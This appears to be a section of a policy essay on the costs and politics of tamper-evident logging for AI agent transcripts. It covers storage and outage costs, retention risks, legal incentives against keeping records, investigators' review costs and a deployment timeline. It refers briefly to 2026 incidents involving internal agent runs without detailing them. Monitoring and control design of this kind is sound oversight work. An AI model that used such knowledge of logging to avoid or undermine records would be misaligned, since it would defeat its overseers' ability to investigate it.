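Internal use is also growing. OpenAI's researchers each use about $600 of tokens a day, and some use more than $7,000 (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*). At $600 a day, a thousand researchers would use $150 million of tokens in 250 working days. That is more than the example's middle estimate for the log, taps and recomputation combined, so a company that accepts such bills should be able to afford these measures.

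Delays could cost more than any of the equipment except attested hardware. If agents can act only after the log has issued a receipt, a logging failure stops their work. The example developer spends $28 billion a year on research computing, or $77 million a day. A logging system that worked 99.9% of the time would be down for almost nine hours a year, and if these outages stopped all research, they would waste about $28 million of computing. The developer can limit this loss by blocking only risky actions, such as connections to the internet, during an outage and letting other work continue with a local record.

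Researchers will also avoid a system that slows them down, perhaps by running agents on machines without it. It would help for the developer to build logging into the standard tools for starting a job, so that avoiding it takes more effort than using it.

### The risks of keeping good records

A company that keeps transcripts for a year instead of 30 days holds about twelve times as much text that a thief could steal or a court could demand. Customers' prompts may contain medical records, source code or passwords. Internal transcripts may reveal how the company trains its models, which would interest competitors and foreign governments. OpenAI's dispute with the publishers shows how quickly stored conversations can be sought in a lawsuit.

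Splitting the keys between outside holders reduces the risk of theft but slows investigations. A simpler measure would be to delete most of the text of customers' transcripts after 30 days, while keeping internal transcripts and cryptographic commitments to the customers' transcripts for several years. Investigators would lose some evidence, mainly about attacks by customers that nobody notices within the 30 days.

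Good records can also be used against the company that keeps them. According to OpenAI's account, staff looked into an alert on June 27 and let the run continue. A victim's lawyer could use a tamper-evident record of that decision to argue that OpenAI had been warned, and the company could hardly dispute the record's authenticity. A developer with worse records would be harder to blame, so a cautious legal department may recommend routine deletion as long as the law allows it.

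A complete log can also benefit the developer by clearing it of an attack it did not commit and by helping staff find an incident early, which limits the damage. But being able to clear itself helps a developer only if someone accuses it, and victims who never notice an attack will not accuse anyone. Without a duty to keep logs, a developer that expects to be guilty more often than falsely accused has little financial reason to keep them.

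### Investigators' time

Reading transcripts is the main expense of an investigation. METR and Redwood spent $400,000 in credits on about 1,300 transcripts, roughly $300 each. At that price, examining the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's first search flagged would have cost about $2.8 billion. Anthropic's review must have been much more superficial, which is one reason to doubt that it found everything. Structured log entries would reduce how much a model has to read.

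### Who would pay, and who objects

The developer would pay most of these costs at first and could pass some on to customers. A 2.4% rise in compute costs matters to a company near break-even. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company went back to an operating loss that quarter, losing $567 million. The example's middle estimate would have added about $240 million to that loss.

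Cloud companies would have to take part too. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and some of the records may be on their systems. In some newer deals, Anthropic buys the chips and equips data centers that other companies operate (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). This could help investigators, because the operator controls the building and could look after the taps, but it would also give Anthropic and the operator a reason to dispute who pays.

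Ideally, witnesses and investigators would not depend on the developer for money. METR and Redwood could not have read the transcripts without OpenAI's credits. A fee on all frontier developers, collected by a regulator, would avoid this dependence and cost each developer little.

Developers seem more willing to adopt measures that their rivals must also adopt. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes Anthropic for playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In his reading, Anthropic accepts embedded evaluators on its own but wants other measures to apply across the industry. It also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it builds self-improving AI. A company that believes this will worry more about delays, even of a week, than about storage costs.

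Concern about losing ground to competitors is a good reason to make attestation rules industry-wide, since attestation is expensive and may slow research. It is a poor reason to avoid making cryptographic commitments to internal transcripts, which cost too little to affect competition. A stronger objection to witnessed logs is that they could reveal a company's business volume, but building a separate hash tree for each minute's records largely addresses this. If regulators adopted Strauss and O'Reilly's proposal, companies would have to publish their token volumes anyway.

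### What could start now

| Time to deploy | Measures | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks | Commitments to internal transcripts, hourly roots sent to outsiders, exact timestamps, longer retention | Staff time |
| Months | Separate loggers on model servers and network gateways, several witnesses, committed seeds, spot checks by recomputation, attestation on chips that support it | Changes to many research systems |
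| One to three years | Network taps at the edge, neutral rooms for searches, split keys for customers' text | Testing by attackers and agreement on the rules |
| 2029 or later | Proofs of training, secure enclosures built into chips, proofs for all output | New hardware or far cheaper proofs |

These times are guesses, except those in the last row, which follow the schedules of the researchers who proposed the first two measures. Cankaya wants a verification system that operators can add to existing data centers in weeks or months. That may be realistic once a tested design exists, but so far the secure gateway has run only in simulation. Taps on the copper cables inside server racks would take longer. Cankaya expects them to need at least a year of preparation before anyone could manufacture them.

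Internal agent runs like those behind the 2026 incidents are the best place to start logging, because they involve no customer data. Storing a year of their text would cost about $12 million, and 20 engineers would bring the total to $32 million, or less than 0.1% of the example's compute spending. Customer traffic can follow once the developer has fixed the problems found in its own systems. Attestation for training should come last, because it costs the most and its effect on large runs is still unclear.
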